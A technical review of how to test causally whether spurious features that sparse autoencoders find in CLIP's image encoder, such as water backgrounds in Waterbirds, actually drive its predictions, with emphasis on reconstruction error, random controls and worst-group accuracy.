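# Causal tests of whether spurious features found by sparse dictionaries drive CLIP's predictions

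## CLIP's predictions, sparse dictionaries and the interventions that test them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pushed the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together. Many larger systems now use CLIP's image encoder as their visual component, so a weakness in it can carry over to them. For example, it might lead a system to label a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it.

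Since 2024, several research groups have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on CLIP's image encoder. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the encoder's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Some of these directions correspond to backgrounds, written words, watermarks, colour casts or gender. Finding such a direction shows that the encoder represents the property, but testing whether CLIP's predictions depend on it requires removing or changing the direction and measuring the output.

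### From picture to prediction

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered it for all the mismatched ones. (Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

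In the CLIP versions that matter most here, the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and adds a class (CLS) token that belongs to no patch. The tokens exchange information through a series of layers. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token, x. Apart from a normalisation step, it multiplies x by a projection matrix W, and Wx is the image's vector in the space that images and captions share.

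Zero-shot classification uses no labelled images. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns each text into a vector t_c. The score of class c is the cosine similarity between Wx and t_c, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Since the length of Wx is the same for every class and the text vectors all have length 1, the ranking depends only on the dot products Wx · t_c. Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot classifier is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder.

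A linear probe is also a linear classifier, but its weights come from labelled images. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes x for each training image and fits a logistic regression, which gives class c the score w_c · x plus a constant. For vision transformers, Radford and colleagues fitted the probe to the features before the projection.

The two classifiers can therefore depend on different parts of the same activation. In CLIP's vision transformers, Wx has fewer dimensions than x, so the projection removes some components of x. A probe on x can use those components, but the zero-shot score cannot depend on them. The zero-shot classifier's weights also reflect how words and pictures went together across hundreds of millions of web captions, while the probe's weights reflect whatever separated the classes in one labelled dataset, including shortcuts.

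Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot classification with a probe on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The probe raised their best model's accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy fell slightly on seven other datasets that show similar objects under different conditions. It fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. The one clear gain was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed the procedure used to build ImageNet. The CLIP team could not say with confidence whether the probe's gain came mainly from spurious correlations. They also warned that a zero-shot classifier can exploit a spurious correlation when the pre-training data and the test data share it. A finding about one kind of classifier may therefore not hold for the other, even with the same encoder and the same pictures.

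### What a sparse autoencoder adds

The encoder's neurons, meaning the single coordinates of its activations, are hard to interpret, because one neuron often activates for several unrelated things. An SAE describes the same activation with a much larger set of directions. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, write the decomposition as

x = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation at the layer under study. Each dictionary entry j is a latent. Its decoder direction vⱼ is a fixed vector of length 1, and its activation aⱼ is a number that varies between pictures and is usually zero. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary misses.

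Dreyer and colleagues trained dictionaries of 30,000 latents on the final class token and allowed at most 64 to be active at once. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, used 49,152 latents for activations of 768 numbers. They penalized large latent activations in the training loss instead of capping the number of active latents. Their SAE covers the patch tokens as well as the class token, so it shows where in the image a latent is active.

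Neither training objective involves classification. An SAE learns to reconstruct x from a few latents, so a direction can enter the dictionary because it explains much of the variation in x, even if no class score depends on it.

Latents come without names, so researchers usually name one by running a large set of pictures through the encoder and looking for what the pictures that activate it most have in common. Lim and colleagues used this method to find a latent that responds to the printed word "milk". Dreyer and colleagues automated the naming. They averaged the vectors that a second CLIP-style model gives to the top pictures, measured the average's similarity to the vector of each label in a long list, subtracted its similarity to an empty prompt, and assigned the label with the highest result.

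The method can only choose a label that is on the list. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the model that does the matching may also have spurious correlations of its own. The top pictures reveal little about what the latent does at modest activations, and if all of them show ducks on ponds, "duck" and "pond" fit equally well.

### Spurious features and worst-group accuracy

A spurious feature is a property that goes with a class in some data but does not define the class. The standard example is water behind a bird. To study it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (forest), a process *ExMap* (2024) describes in detail. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species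 as landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Bird type and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on this data, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The average stays high because few pictures show a bird against a mismatched background.

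Researchers commonly treat worst-group accuracy as a measure of reliance on the spurious feature, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) does. The inference is reasonable but loose. In the experiments of *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), changing the mix of species within the minority group caused a notable drop in accuracy for most methods, although the group's background stayed the same. Some waterbirds on land are probably just hard to recognise. Editing a model can also raise accuracy for waterbirds on land without reducing its reliance on the background. If the edit tilts the classifier towards "waterbird" on every picture, accuracy will rise for that group and fall for landbirds, so accuracy for all four groups is needed to detect this.

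### Represented, able to change the output, and used

Statements such as "CLIP has a water latent" often conflate three claims. The first is that the encoder represents water, meaning that something in x differs systematically between pictures with and without water. The second is that intervening on that part of x can change the output. The third, which is the one that matters for spurious features, is that ordinary predictions depend on it. This means that on unaltered pictures, with the latent at its natural activation, CLIP would have given a different answer or score without it.

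A latent's activation and its name support only the claim about representation. A little arithmetic shows why. Take a latent in the last layer and leave the normalisation aside. It adds aⱼ(Wvⱼ) · t_c to the dot product for class c. Its influence on the choice between waterbird and landbird is therefore

aⱼ (Wvⱼ) · (t_waterbird − t_landbird)

This product can be close to zero even when the latent is strongly active and "water" is an accurate name for it, because Wvⱼ can be nearly at right angles to the difference between the two text vectors. For a linear probe, the corresponding quantity is aⱼvⱼ · (w_waterbird − w_landbird), which can be large for the same latent. In earlier layers there is no such simple product, because the latent's contribution still passes through the remaining layers, which may amplify or discard it.

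A latent's correlation with a class also doesn't show that the classifier uses it. In Waterbirds, a water latent correlates with the waterbird class because the dataset's creators put most waterbirds on water backgrounds. The correlation would exist even if the classifier used only beak shape.

Language model researchers met the same problem earlier, when they trained probes to recover grammatical properties from a model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) pointed to evidence that probes can find properties the model's task didn't require. To address this, it removed the property from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

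In an experiment on CLIP, Lim and colleagues switched off the latents most often active across ImageNet as a whole, and zero-shot accuracy hardly changed until they had switched off many of them. When they instead took each class in turn and switched off the latents most often active for its images, accuracy fell sharply. A likely reason for the difference is that a latent active for every class pushes all the class scores in much the same direction and leaves their order unchanged.

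### The interventions

Experiments on CLIP repeatedly use five kinds of intervention, which change the input to the rest of the model as follows (aⱼ, vⱼ and x are defined above).

| Intervention | Activation passed on |
|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | x − aⱼvⱼ |
| Replacement by the mean āⱼ | x − (aⱼ − āⱼ)vⱼ |
| Clamping to a value s | x + (s − aⱼ)vⱼ |
| Projection | x − (x · vⱼ)vⱼ |
| Editing the pixels | the activation that the encoder computes for the edited picture |

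Zero-ablation tests whether the latent is necessary for a prediction. Some experimenters set aⱼ to zero and pass on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This also discards ε(x), so the measured effect combines that loss with the effect of the latent. Zero is a natural value for a sparse latent, which is off in most pictures. A neuron may never be near zero in normal operation, so replacing its activation with the mean is a gentler test. The mean also helps with a latent that is about equally active in every picture. Zeroing such a latent shifts all predictions by a constant amount, whereas using the mean leaves them almost unchanged because it removes only the variation between pictures.

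A feature may still matter to CLIP's prediction even if ablating one latent has no effect. A dictionary can contain several latents for water, and if one is removed, the others may carry enough of the information to keep the prediction the same. Ablating all of them together avoids this problem, if the experimenter can find them all.

Clamping a latent, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value, tests whether it is enough to change a prediction. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) clamped latents on every patch and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. Some latents had little or no effect. The researchers offered several possible reasons, including that a latent may work only together with others, or that clamping pushes the activations too far from anything the encoder normally produces.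 If clamping a latent to a very high value does change the prediction, the latent can influence CLIP, but ordinary photographs may never activate it that strongly.

Researchers can test sufficiency without setting latents to unnatural values. In their class-level experiment, Lim and colleagues either removed each class's top latents and kept the rest, or kept only those top latents. Accuracy fell as they removed more top latents and rose as they kept more. This is good evidence that the top latents as a group carry what the classifier needs, but it doesn't show whether any single one does.

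Projection removes everything that lies along a direction, whatever its source. The amount it takes out is

x · vⱼ = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) + b · vⱼ + ε(x) · vⱼ

so it includes the contributions of other latents whose directions overlap with vⱼ, along with a share of the constant and of the reconstruction error. Projection is more thorough than ablation and less selective. It also works without a dictionary, because a researcher with labelled pictures can use the difference between the average activation with the property and the average without it as the direction.

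Pixel edits, such as pasting the same bird onto a different background or tinting a photograph, directly test whether the whole system relies on a visible property. The result does not depend on the quality of any dictionary. However, pixel edits cannot identify the latent responsible, and they may change more than intended, for instance by leaving sharp edges around a cut-out bird. They are probably most useful as a check on the other methods. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, recoloured skin photographs to confirm a dependence on red tints that they had suspected from their latents.

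The choice of outcome affects what these tests can detect. The similarity score is the most sensitive. CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned factor, capped at 100 during training, before converting them to probabilities, so at the cap a gap of only 0.01 between two classes gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. Accuracy changes only when the top class changes, so an ablation that slightly lowers many correct scores may not affect it. Average accuracy can also mislead when the feature is spurious. If CLIP depends on the background, removing the water latents should lower accuracy for waterbirds on water and raise it for landbirds on water, and the two effects may largely cancel in the average. Worst-group accuracy can reveal such effects, but the accuracy of each group is better.

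### Why a random control is needed

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so a drop in accuracy after ablating a feature is not by itself evidence about that feature. To control for this, experimenters can remove the same amount of something chosen at random and compare the two drops.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows how much the removal method and a random control can affect the conclusion. It tests whether the language model BERT uses grammatical relations between words when it predicts a word. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any intervention. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier for the property and projects out the direction it finds, removed 779 directions and lowered accuracy to 8.7%. Removing 779 random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so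 the first drop is not good evidence that BERT relies on grammar. Projecting out the differences between class averages removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random directions. This comparison does support the claim that BERT uses grammar. Giving the model the correct grammatical labels back raised accuracy to 96.8%, which suggests that the missing grammar had caused most of the loss.

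A control can also show that an effect is smaller than it seems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) removed the attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for a given linguistic property in GPT-2, another language model. For one property, the roles that words play in an event, removing these heads raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.1 more than removing the same number of heads at random.

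A random control for an SAE ablation is fairer if it draws latents that are active on the same pictures, ideally at similar strength. In a dictionary of 30,000 latents with at most 64 active per picture, a random draw of 100 latents will include on average about 0.2 that are active on a given picture. Ablating those 100 does nothing to most pictures, so nearly any ablation of active latents will look impressive by comparison. The random baseline of Dreyer and colleagues meets the first condition, since it removes the active latents in random order. Joseph and colleagues also ablated at random, and they applied their procedure for selecting latents to the encoder's own neurons to test whether the dictionary isolates the feature any better than those neurons do.

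## What replacing a layer with its reconstruction does to the test

Some SAE experiments replace the layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction before they ablate anything, a step called splicing in. This removes the reconstruction error from both the ablated run and the random control run. The random control corrects for the damage that any removal does, but it can't correct for a change that every condition shares. In experiments on CLIP, splicing alone has lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points, and it has sometimes improved the output.

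### The PatchSAE masking experiment

PatchSAE, the dictionary of Lim and colleagues, reconstructs the output of layer 11 in a 12-layer CLIP model (ViT-B/16). At that layer each picture has 196 patch tokens and a class token, and on average about 149 of the 49,152 latents are active on a token. To find the latents that matter for a class, the researchers counted the tokens in the class's training pictures on which each latent's activation exceeded a small threshold, then took the k latents with the highest counts.

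For each test picture, the experiment computed the latent activations, set some to zero, decoded the rest and passed the result to the last layer in place of the original activation. Some runs kept only the top k latents, and others kept all but the top k. CLIP then classified the picture zero-shot, using 80 prompt templates per class.

On ImageNet, the intact model scored 68.25%. With every latent on, so that only the reconstruction error was missing, it scored 64.82%. With every latent off, it scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Lim and colleagues treat the 3.4-point loss as small, and it is small compared with the drop to chance, but the effect of one background latent could easily be smaller than 3.4 points.

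They ran two controls, one that removed the latents most often active across the whole dataset and one that removed the same number of latents at random. Both had little effect until they removed many latents. But most random draws remove nothing, because the dictionary is so sparse that only 0.3 of every 100 latents are active on a given token, on average. The dataset-level control is better in this respect, though its latents still don't match the class-level ones in strength.

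The mask for a test picture also depends on the correct answer, because the top latents belong to a class. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the method as class-conditioned. Keeping only the latents typical of hens on a picture of a hen gives the classifier a hint that it wouldn't have in normal use, which weakens the masking experiment as evidence about how CLIP makes its ordinary predictions.

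Lim and colleagues ran the same masks on MaPLe, a version of CLIP with extra learned tokens that adapt it to one dataset. On half the classes of a flower dataset, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56.32% to 88.07%, yet the top latents hardly changed. On average, 10.81 latents per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only about 0.01 became or stopped being highly active. MaPLe was also more accurate than CLIP with the same number of latents switched on. They conclude that adaptation mostly changes how existing latents map to classes, which fits the distinction between what an encoder represents and what its predictions use. However, their count would miss any change in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture.

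The paper doesn't make clear whether the masking curves include that missing part. In a footnote, Lim and colleagues write that they "add reconstruction score" when they replace the layer's output, and they cite Anthropic's work on steering a language model. This presumably means they added the reconstruction error back, but they don't say for which results. They kept the same wording in the version published at ICLR 2025.

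The accuracies suggest that the test leaves out the reconstruction error. The reconstruction plus the error is exactly the original activation, so keeping all latents and restoring the error would have given 68.25%, not 64.82%. With all latents off, exactly one picture in 1,000 is correct. This is the expected result without the error, because every token of every picture becomes the same constant vector b and CLIP gives every picture the same answer. With the error restored, the last layer would have received b + ε(x), which differs between pictures and would probably have allowed better than chance accuracy. These two results are the end points of the masking curves, so the error is probably missing from the points between them as well.

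### Splicing in compared with error-preserving ablation

Let f stand for everything that happens between the layer under study and the class margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its rival. Write ε for ε(x), and let k be the latent that the experimenter wants to test. Four margins are then of interest:

- intact: f(x)
- spliced in: f(x − ε)
- ablated inside the reconstruction: f(x − ε − aₖvₖ)
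- error-preserving ablation: f(x − aₖvₖ)

An experimenter can easily ablate a latent without adding the SAE's reconstruction error to the activation. They run the SAE, store the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, set the latent to zero, decode, and add the stored difference back. The result is the original activation minus the latent's contribution.

Suppose the experimenter ablates inside the reconstruction and compares the result with the intact model. The measured effect splits into two parts:

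f(x − ε − aₖvₖ) − f(x) = [f(x − ε) − f(x)] + [f(x − ε − aₖvₖ) − f(x − ε)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the reconstruction error and does not depend on latent k. The second is the effect of ablating the latent after the error has been removed. If f is linear, with f(x) = w · x plus a constant, the first bracket equals −w · ε and the second equals −aₖ(w · vₖ). The second is then what error-preserving ablation measures, so comparing with the spliced-in run instead of the intact one would remove the problem. If f is not linear, removing the error can also change the latent's measured effect.

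A made-up example shows how large the confusion can be. CLIP classifies a picture of a waterbird on land, and the margin is the waterbird score minus the landbird score, ignoring normalisation. An object latent contributes +0.30 to the margin, a background latent −0.20, and the reconstruction error −0.15.

| Condition | Object latent | Background latent | Error | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
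| Intact | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 | landbird |
| Spliced in | +0.30 | −0.20 | none | +0.10 | waterbird |
| Ablated inside the reconstruction | +0.30 | none | none | +0.30 | waterbird |
| Error-preserving ablation | +0.30 | none | −0.15 | +0.15 | waterbird |

Replacing the layer with its reconstruction corrects the prediction before any latent is ablated. If an experimenter then ablates the background latent inside the reconstruction and compares the result with the intact model, the margin rises by 0.35, and the experimenter may credit the whole increase to the background. Ablating the latent while keeping the reconstruction error raises the margin by 0.20, which is the latent's own contribution. The other 0.15 comes from discarding the error.

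The choice of baseline also affects the measured change in accuracy, even when the margins add up exactly. Removing the background latent raises the margin by 0.20 from either baseline. This corrects a wrong answer when measured from the intact model, but changes no answer when measured from the spliced-in model, because the answer was already right. Counting corrected pictures could therefore suggest that the latent matters or that it doesn't, depending on the baseline.

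Error-preserving ablation can also miss part of the background's influence. Suppose that −0.10 of the error's −0.15 comes from background information that the dictionary never isolated. The background's full influence on the margin is then 0.30, but the ablation still gives 0.20. Removing all of the background would bring the margin to +0.25 instead of +0.15. The ablation's figure is a lower bound here only because the background left in the error pushes the margin in the same direction as the latent. If it pushed the other way, the ablation would overstate the total.

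Projecting out the decoder direction would remove any part of the leftover background that lies along it. This is one reason masking latents and projecting out directions can give different results when researchers try to remove gender information from CLIP.

### Class information that the dictionary loses

Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much splicing in the reconstruction reduces accuracy, using three datasets and two sizes of CLIP. For each dataset, they trained SAEs on the class token of its training images, without labels. They replaced the class token with its reconstruction, either at the final layer only or at every layer, and classified the images zero-shot. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

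| Dataset | CLIP model | Intact | Spliced in, final layer | Spliced in, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 61.07 | 58.22 | 58.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 63.96 | 63.42 | 64.05 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | ViT-B/32 | 51.76 | 48.08 | 47.45 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | ViT-B/16 | 55.06 | 51.43 | 51.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 56.64 | 36.33 | 30.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 61.08 | 54.84 | 52.96 |

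Only one of the twelve runs with spliced-in reconstructions matched the intact model. On Tiny-ImageNet with the smaller model, replacing just the final layer with its reconstruction lowered accuracy by 20 points. If someone ablated a background latent inside that reconstruction and compared the result with the intact model, they would mostly be measuring the dictionary's reconstruction error.

The same experiments show that how the reconstruction error is handled can reverse a conclusion. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried amplifying all the latents that were active on a picture. When they did this inside the reconstruction, multiplying the activations by 1.5, accuracy on CUB-200 with the smaller model was 2.35 points below the intact model's. When they instead added the amplified part to the original activation, accuracy was 0.93 points above the intact model's. On Tiny-ImageNet the differences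 were −17.15 and +1.50. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the strength of the amplification probably differed between the two versions. But on four of their six combinations of dataset and model, amplifying the active latents helped in one version and hurt in the other.

Their additive method keeps the original activation, but its edits can still introduce reconstruction error. All active latents' contributions sum to x − b − ε, so adding α times this sum also adds −αε. The fewer latents an experimenter edits, the less this matters, and editing a single latent only adds a multiple of its decoder direction.

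Whether a dictionary loses much depends on the pictures. Chatzoudis and colleagues use a measure called the fraction of variance unexplained, which for one picture is

FVU(x) = ‖ε‖² / ‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 means that the dictionary does worse than giving the mean for every picture. When they trained a single SAE on all three datasets together, the FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on CUB-200. Steering with that SAE helped on the first two and lowered accuracy on CUB-200 by 2.95 points for one model and 5.84 for the other, even though the SAE had seen the bird pictures in training. Perhaps the birds made up too small a share of the training set to earn many latents.

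*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. SAEs trained on broad text use their limited number of latents for frequent, generic patterns, and training only on medical text improved the reconstruction. An experimenter who applies a dictionary trained on ImageNet to bird collages or skin photographs should therefore expect a larger error than the one reported for ImageNet.

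The number of latents allowed to be active also matters. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a toolkit for interpreting vision models, found that SAEs for a CLIP model's patches needed 500 or more active latents per patch to explain about as much variance as SAEs for GPT-2 do with 12 to 74 per token. Even their dictionaries limited to 64 or 128 active latents contained latents that responded to several unrelated things. A cap of 64 makes a dictionary easier to interpret, but on CLIP it may leave a good deal of ordinary visual information in the reconstruction error.

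Uneven reconstruction error across pictures is a particular problem for worst-group accuracy. If a dictionary reconstructs waterbirds on land less well than waterbirds on water, splicing in the reconstruction will hurt the first group more, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the background. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) shows that, in language models, the tokens that larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs do. So a bigger dictionary is unlikely to even out the error by itself.

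Chatzoudis and colleagues skipped the edit for any picture whose FVU exceeded a threshold. On a dataset of aircraft, the shared SAE had lowered accuracy from 24.87% to 18.57%, and the threshold brought it back to 24.87% because almost every picture was skipped. In a causal test, dropping badly reconstructed pictures might remove the unusual combinations of bird and background that the test needs. Reporting the FVU for each group instead avoids this risk.

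### When the reconstruction improves the output

Splicing in the reconstruction can also reduce a model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Joseph and colleagues found this in some layers among the more than 80 dictionaries they released for CLIP and for DINO, a vision model trained without captions. The effect was clear for CLIP dictionaries trained on the class token with 64 active latents, and it grew towards the later layers. They saw no significant improvement for dictionaries trained only on image patches. They suggest that the SAE may remove noise from the activation, but say that the precise mechanism is unclear.

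PatchSAE has the same property. Lim and colleagues report a contrastive loss, which CLIP was trained to minimise, of 1.885 with the reconstruction spliced in and 1.962 without it. They present similar losses as a sign of good reconstruction, which is reasonable as a rough check, but the loss is lower with the reconstruction. Their variants for a larger CLIP model, which use dictionaries for the class token, hint at the cause. With a strong sparsity penalty, fewer than 6 latents were active on average and the reconstruction was poorer, yet the loss fell from 1.856 to 1.693. With no sparsity penalty, the reconstruction was almost exact and the loss was almost unchanged (1.926 against 1.927). The improvement therefore seems to come from what the SAE discards, which is consistent with noise removal.

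The same PatchSAE dictionary that improved the loss lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points. The reconstruction may make CLIP less confident in some of its wrong answers, which would lower the loss, while blurring a few distinctions it needs to rank the right class first. The two measurements may also have used different texts. Either way, showing that an SAE preserves the model's loss does not show that it preserves the predictions.

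An accidental gain in accuracy can be mistaken for the repair of a spurious feature. If the reconstruction discards some background information, using it in place of the layer's output might by itself raise accuracy for waterbirds on land, and the experimenter may credit the latent ablated afterwards. None of the measurements above separates the pictures by group, so it isn't known how often this happens. Running the model with the reconstruction and nothing ablated, then scoring each group, would be enough to detect it.

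### Spurious information left in the error

Keeping the error protects the test from the problems above, but any background information in the error stays in the model. How serious this is depends on whether the error contains information the model uses or only noise. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models and may not fully apply to CLIP.

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) replaced an activation of GPT-2 with the SAE's reconstruction, and then with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Across two million tokens, the reconstruction changed the predicted word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did. The ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7, for SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a random vector did, and many others changed them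 far more.

The SAE's errors may hit especially important directions, but Gurnee also raised the possibility that the random baseline was too gentle. If activations mostly vary in only some directions and the others don't affect the model's output, much of a random vector's length lies in those other directions. A commenter on the post argued that a small random vector is nearly at right angles to every direction that later layers read, so it barely affects them. Later experiments support this explanation. Engels and colleagues report that the excess disappeared in two follow-up studies that replaced the random vector with a step along the difference between two real activations.

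So the SAE's errors are probably not unusually harmful compared with natural changes of the same size. The original finding still matters for a test on CLIP, though, because the length of an error is a poor guide to its effect on the output. An error that looks small can change the output about as much as a real difference between two pictures.

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation, using SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Depending on the dictionary, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. They checked that this wasn't only because the SAE makes its activations too small, and they take it to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces. The error was less predictable with wider dictionaries and with more active latents, as one would expect if such SAEs pick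 up more of the missing features.

SAEs trained on the remaining, nonlinear part of the error reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear part. In the middle layers, the size of the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, if the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues found that both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size. If CLIP is similar, a missed background feature is more likely to be in the linear part, where a larger or more specialised dictionary might find it. The nonlinear part may remain however large the dictionary becomes.

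One approach to this problem is to treat the error as a separate component. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) traced which SAE latents in a language model affect a given behaviour. One of their cases was a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, where gender is a spurious feature. They found many components that detect gendered pronouns or names, and they ablated latents such as one that responded to female-related words, while a latent for nursing terms is plainly relevant to the task.

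*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies the same method to a classifier of this kind built on the small language model Pythia-70M. The method treats the model as a graph whose nodes are latents and SAE errors at particular token positions, and estimates each node's effect on the output. If an error node has a large effect, the dictionary is missing something important at that point.

The equivalent for CLIP's final layer takes one line. Leaving normalisation aside, the error's contribution to the choice between the two bird classes is

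(Wε) · (t_waterbird − t_landbird)

An experimenter can compute the contribution of the reconstruction error ε for every picture and compare it with the contributions of the latents. A large contribution doesn't show what the error contains, so they could also compare the average error on pictures with and without water, or train a linear classifier to recognise the background from ε alone. If that classifier does well and the error pushes pictures on land towards "landbird", ablating the background latents has understated CLIP's reliance on the background.

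### Effects that do not add up

The worked example assumes that contributions add. Even at the very end of CLIP this is only approximately true, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the image vector. Suppose this vector has length 1, the error and the background latent account for 19% and 17% of its squared length, and both are at right angles to everything else. Splicing in the reconstruction shortens the vector to 0.9, and ablating the background latent as well shortens it to 0.8. Dividing by these lengths gives margins of +0.11 and +0.375, so the latent appears to have an effect of 0.26 inside the reconstruction, compared with 0.21 when the error is kept. Before normalisation, both effects were 0.20.

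The division changes margins and probabilities but not the ranking of the classes. The layer normalisation before the projection can also change which class ranks first, because it rescales the activation and then adds a learned constant that stays the same size when everything else grows or shrinks. Chatzoudis and colleagues rescale each edited activation to its original length to keep it comparable with CLIP's original.

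In GPT-2, the damage from a reconstruction came mainly from its direction. Gurnee kept the direction of the original activation and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, which had almost no effect on the predictions. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original length did not reduce its damage. This may not hold for CLIP, whose output is a similarity rather than a distribution over the next word, but it suggests that rescaling alone won't repair a poor reconstruction.

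For dictionaries in earlier layers, the rest of the network is a bigger source of interaction. PatchSAE's reconstruction passes through a complete transformer layer, in which the class token collects information from the patches. Without the error on the patches, the class token may collect different information, so a latent with little influence on the intact model could gain influence, or an influential one could lose it. The table of spliced-in accuracies contains a small sign of such interactions. For the larger model on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, replacing the class token at every layer reduced accuracy slightly less than replacing it only at the last one, which could not happen if the losses simply added up.

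### What a sound test reports

Four conditions are enough to separate the effect of the tested latents, S, from the effect of the dictionary. R is a random set of latents with the same size as S and similar activation.

| Condition | Activation passed on | Comparison with the intact run gives |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | x | the starting point |
| Spliced in | x − ε | the loss or gain due to the dictionary alone |
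| Ablated, error kept | x − Σ aⱼvⱼ over S | the effect of the latents under test |
| Randomly ablated, error kept | x − Σ aⱼvⱼ over R | the effect of removing latents of no special interest |

PatchSAE's ImageNet experiment has versions of all four, which is enough to show that the class-level latents matter. Its ablations apparently discard the reconstruction error, so they should be compared with 64.82%, not 68.25%. To support a claim about a particular latent, the experiment would need ablations that preserve the error and a matched random control.

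An experimenter can also ablate S inside the reconstruction and compare the result with the spliced-in run. If the measured effect clearly differs from the one obtained with the error preserved, the latents and the error interact, and neither number alone is the effect of ablating S. Switching off every latent while keeping the error, so that the model receives only b + ε, takes little extra compute. Accuracy well above chance in that run would show that the error carries class information that ablating latents cannot remove. Dictionaries with random directions instead test whether training the SAE contributed anything to the result.

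A test of spurious features needs, for each condition, the accuracy on every group and the numbers of images whose predictions changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

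## Clamping latents to count how many can move the output

Ablating a latent can change the output only on pictures where the latent is active, but clamping can force any latent to a high activation on any picture. Joseph and colleagues clamped latents in a CLIP dictionary and found that about one in nine can change the model's output. That count depends heavily on how strong the clamp is, and it does not measure how many latents affect CLIP's ordinary predictions.

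### The dictionaries

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Each SAE reconstructs the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. This vector has 768 numbers per token, and each SAE has 64 times as many latents (49,152). The "vanilla" SAEs use a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and a penalty on large activations, so the number of active latents varies. The top-k SAEs keep only the 64, 128 or 256 largest activations.

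They trained the general-purpose dictionaries on ImageNet, and others on the pictures of a specific task, either CelebA (photographs of celebrities) or Waterbirds, so that more latents would correspond to features relevant to that task. They enlarged Waterbirds by adding rotated, cropped, flipped and higher-contrast copies of its pictures.

In the vanilla dictionaries, 300 to 700 latents are active on a typical patch, with more at the centre of the image than at the edges. A CLIP latent is therefore usually one of several hundred contributing to a patch, which is one reason it may have little visible effect unless an experimenter raises its activation far above its natural level.

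### The steerability score

The score compares CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after clamping. For a given picture, word w has probability P(w) in the intact model. Setting one latent to a strength s on every patch gives new probabilities P̃(w). The steerability score of latent j is

Sⱼ = Σ_w mean over pictures of (P̃(w) − P(w))²

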